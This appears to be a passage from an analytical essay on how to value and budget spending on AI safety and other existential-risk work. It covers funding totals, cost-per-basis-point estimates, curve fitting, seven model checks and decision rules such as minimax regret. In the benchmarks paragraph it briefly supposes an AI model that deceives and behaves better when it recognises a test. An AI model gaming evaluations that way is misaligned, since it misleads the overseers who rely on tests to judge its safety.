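The apparent tripling is unreliable. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, while its 2025 figure covers only AI safety. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Several of the 2026 figures are plans. For example, the OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. An earlier 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview by doubling a half-year total. The table also leaves out what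 AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work, which could be more than some of the amounts listed.

Biosecurity is harder to count, since much of the relevant work is part of public health and defence, and there seems to be no comparable total for the field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers only the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It attributes 86 percent of about $34 million to AI and 7 percent, or about $2.4 million, to biosecurity. The author assigned each organisation to one or two causes after looking at its website. These figures reflect one donor's priorities and are of little use for estimating the size of the field.

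### Why nobody can measure the central parameter

The ideal test of how much risk a programme removes would compare extinction rates across many copies of the world, half of them with the programme. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned, says such a trial is impossible and looks for partial substitutes. One is to compare applicants who narrowly won a place on a research fellowship with those who narrowly missed it. That could show whether the fellowship produces more safety researchers, but not how much those researchers reduce the risk.

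Papers and citations have the same gap. Citation counts also show only how unequal projects turned out to be, while a funder's returns also depend on how much of that inequality was predictable. Cook and Corlouer suggest estimating returns to research from citations or from votes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Their exponent of 0.3 implies that the best 20 percent of spending produces about 60 percent of the progress. If citations are that concentrated, a funder who could identify the best fifth of projects in advance would face steeply diminishing returns, because each later project would be worse. A funder who couldn't tell the projects apart could expect 20 percent of the citations from the first 20 percent of spending, so returns would be linear.

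Benchmarks measure behaviour more directly. Suppose a new training method cuts a model's rate of deception on a test from 20 to 5 percent. If all the hazard falls in proportion, the method has achieved two halvings. If deception of the kind tested accounts for only 30 percent of the hazard, the total falls by 22.5 percent, or about a third of a halving. That 30 percent share can't be estimated from the benchmark, and it would be lower still if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

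Finding and fixing faults is a real success, but the faults that testers miss matter more. Their number can be estimated by comparing what two independent teams find. If each team finds 20 faults and 10 are the same, each found about half of what was there, which suggests 40 faults in total and 10 that neither team found. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, and the faults most likely to cause a catastrophe may well be among them.

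### A curve fitted at one scale and used at another

Without a direct measurement, modellers fit their curves at whatever level of spending they find easiest to imagine. Jones chose a whole year's GDP. With US GDP at about $29 trillion, his baseline implies that this sum removes 25 basis points of risk, where a basis point is 0.01 percentage points. The curve is slightly steeper near zero, where its slope is

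0.5 × 100 × ln 2 = 34.7 basis points per $29 trillion

The first $1 billion therefore removes about 0.0012 basis points, and a full basis point costs about $840 billion.

*Thresholds* collects or derives much lower figures:

| Source of the figure | Dollars per basis point | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| All the money available for existential risk, if it eliminated the risk | 5.4 million | A very demanding standard for a grant |
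| Technical AI safety research | 27 million (range 1.8 million to 1.25 billion) | A guess at the average cost so far |
| Linch, a forum contributor | 100 million to 1 billion | A gut feeling about available grants |
| A project employing 10 to 100 million people for decades | 3 billion (range 400 million to 23 billion) | The most that humanity could plausibly pay |
| Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy | 20 billion | A price at which the work would still beat global health charities |

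Cotra's figure is an estimate of what a basis point is worth, while the figure for technical research is an estimate of what one costs. *Thresholds* illustrates the difference with headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner but cost less than $500. Someone who mistakes the worth for the price will accept very poor projects.

The estimate for technical research starts from a guess that the AI safety community has so far removed between 1 and 200 basis points of risk, and divides that by the cost of 300 to 10,000 people working for three to seven years. SoGive's editors doubted most of these inputs and thought the community might have removed more risk with fewer people.

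Even so, most of the gap between Jones and these estimates comes from the shape of his curve. Each row of the next table removes the same 25 basis points for $29 trillion:

| Curve | Removed by the first $1 billion | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's exponential | 0.0012 basis points | $840 billion |
| Square root of spending | 0.15 | $6.8 billion |
| Logarithmic, with a scale of $10 billion | 0.30 | $3.3 billion |
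| Logarithmic, with a scale of $1 billion | 1.7 | $590 million |
| Logarithmic, with a scale of $100 million | 4.8 | $210 million |

Jones's curve leaves out the cheap projects that a small donor might find first. Jones also assumes a starting risk of 1 percent, while *Thresholds* uses a total of 7 to 30 percent from all causes. If the risk removed rises in proportion to the starting risk, the $590 million falls to between $20 million and $85 million, which is close to the central estimate for technical research. That agreement isn't evidence for either figure, because the $1 billion scale was chosen only for convenience.

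Using a figure for the next grant to estimate what a government could buy with a thousand times as much money leads to an equally large error in the other direction. At a constant $27 million per basis point, $27 billion would eliminate a 10 percent risk, and Jones's $29 trillion would remove more than a hundred times the maximum possible risk.

### Seven checks

A modeller can catch many of these mistakes before giving any advice by checking the following, in this order.

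1. Units. Rerun the model in months instead of years, or in millions instead of billions, converting every parameter. If the advice changes, there is a mistake. Jones's optimal budget was too high because he set ten years of benefits against one year of costs. *Thresholds* contains a simpler slip. It reports that the research group Rethink Priorities modelled a 0.6 percent reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percent is 60 basis points, so each costs $133 million to $333 million.

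2. Zero and very large inputs. With no spending, the risk should be finite and match what people believe about a world without the programme. With unlimited spending, it should stop at the floor that the mitigable share implies. A bad curve shows up as a negative probability, or as an optimal plan that spends a few dollars every year because the first dollar has an infinite return.

3. The elasticity at today's scale. Suppose spending continues at $1.85 billion a year for ten years. On Jones's baseline curve, 1 percent more money would then lower the remaining risk by only about 0.0002 percent. His rough calculation assumed at least 0.01 percent, which is about 45 times as much. Both numbers come from the same paper, and the conflict appears only when someone evaluates the curve at the level of spending that exists.

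4. Effort by others. On the logarithmic curve with a scale of $1 billion, the first billion removes 1.7 basis points. If other funders will spend $18.5 billion over the decade anyway, the next billion removes only 0.12, and a basis point costs about $8 billion. A model that leaves them out makes every donor look like the first. Their future spending is also very uncertain. TNW reports a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that fortunes from OpenAI and Anthropic could produce about $37 billion a year in new giving to all causes. If a twentieth went to AI safety, it would double the 2026 total.

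5. Harm from the spending. *Thresholds* notes that people from the rationality community, which overlaps with the AI safety community, helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI may attract people who want to build it. Suppose a grant has a 70 percent chance of removing 2 basis points and a 30 percent chance of adding 3. Its expected benefit is 0.5 basis points, compared with 1.4 if the modeller counts harm as zero. At a 40 percent chance of harm, the benefit disappears. If extra money lowers the risk in every run of a model, the modeller has probably excluded harm by assumption.

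6. The functional form as well as the parameters. Varying the effectiveness of a year's GDP in Jones's model from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the cost of the first basis point by a factor of 7, from $2.6 trillion to $360 billion. Changing the curve, as in the table above, changes it by a factor of up to 4,000. A modeller who varies only the parameters will report a range that is much too narrow, and 10 million simulations of the same curve will not widen it.

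7. What would reverse the advice. In Jones's baseline, removing a basis point is worth about $350 billion to Americans alive today. With the costs counted correctly, the best budget is zero, but it becomes positive if the first dollars are 2.4 times as effective as he assumes. The uncertainty is far larger than that, so the advice to spend nothing is fragile. On the logarithmic curve with a scale of $1 billion, the first dollars would have to be about 850 times less effective before spending nothing became best. Gan's required productivity for safety research is a break-even figure of the same kind.

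Break-even figures are also useful for comparing dangers. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off*, the forum question that prompted Linch's estimate, uses Toby Ord's estimate of one in a million for the risk from asteroids this century. Eliminating that risk would reduce existential risk by 0.01 basis points. A funder who pays at most $1 billion per basis point should therefore reject any asteroid programme that costs more than $10 million, even one that eliminates the risk, unless it has other benefits.

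### Deciding when productivity is unknown

A model can pass all seven checks and still leave the productivity of safety work uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The planner then needs a rule for choosing a budget. The following table uses invented numbers for three budgets and three possible levels of productivity. The middle columns give the net benefit in billions of dollars.

| Budget | Work is useless | Fairly productive | Very productive | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
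|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 185 |
| $10 billion | −10 | 40 | 90 | 40 | −10 | 95 |
| $100 billion | −100 | 60 | 185 | 48 | −100 | 100 |

Averaging the results, with each level of productivity equally likely, favours spending $100 billion. A worst-case rule favours spending nothing, because that budget's worst result is the least bad. Minimax regret favours $10 billion. A budget's regret at each level of productivity is how much less it gains than the best budget for that level, and the rule picks the budget whose largest regret is smallest. If the work is very productive, for example, spending $10 billion gains 90 when the best budget gains 185, so its regret is 95.

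Averaging uses all the information in the table, but it needs probabilities that nobody can justify well. If the chance that the work is useless rises from 33 to 40 percent and the other two possibilities remain equally likely, $10 billion becomes the better choice. A planner who wants to know the expected benefit of a fixed budget should average basis points per dollar rather than dollars per basis point. In the *Thresholds* estimate for technical research, the average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, which corresponds to $7.4 million per basis point. The average cost of a basis point is $94 billion, about 13,000 times higher, because a few simulations in which the work achieves almost nothing have enormous costs.

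The worst-case rule doesn't require probabilities, but it implies spending nothing whenever the work might be useless, as it did with Jones's ranges. It makes more sense for choosing between programmes that could do serious harm.

Minimax regret avoids both problems and usually leads to a compromise. Gan uses it to choose a fixed split of computing power before the regulator knows how safety research works. The rule's weakness is that adding an option can change the choice even when the new option is rejected. Suppose the table also included a budget of $200 billion, with net benefits of −200, 20 and 250. The planner would reject it because its largest regret is 200. But the best result for very productive work would now be 250, which would raise the largest regret of the $10 billion budget to 160 and leave that of the $100 billion budget at 100. The planner would therefore switch from $10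 billion to $100 billion.

A planner can also spend in stages, as Lashkari suggested. Suppose the first $10 billion reveals how productive the work is, and the planner spends the other $90 billion only if it is at least fairly productive. With the original three levels, the net benefits become −10, 60 and 185. The average rises to 78 and the largest regret falls to 10, so both averaging and minimax regret favour this plan over any fixed budget. The gain depends on the first stage producing trustworthy evidence. Nobody can observe the risk itself, so that evidence would have to come from fellowships, benchmarks and fault counts, and a misleading benchmark could lead the planner to spend the remaining $90 billion on useless work.
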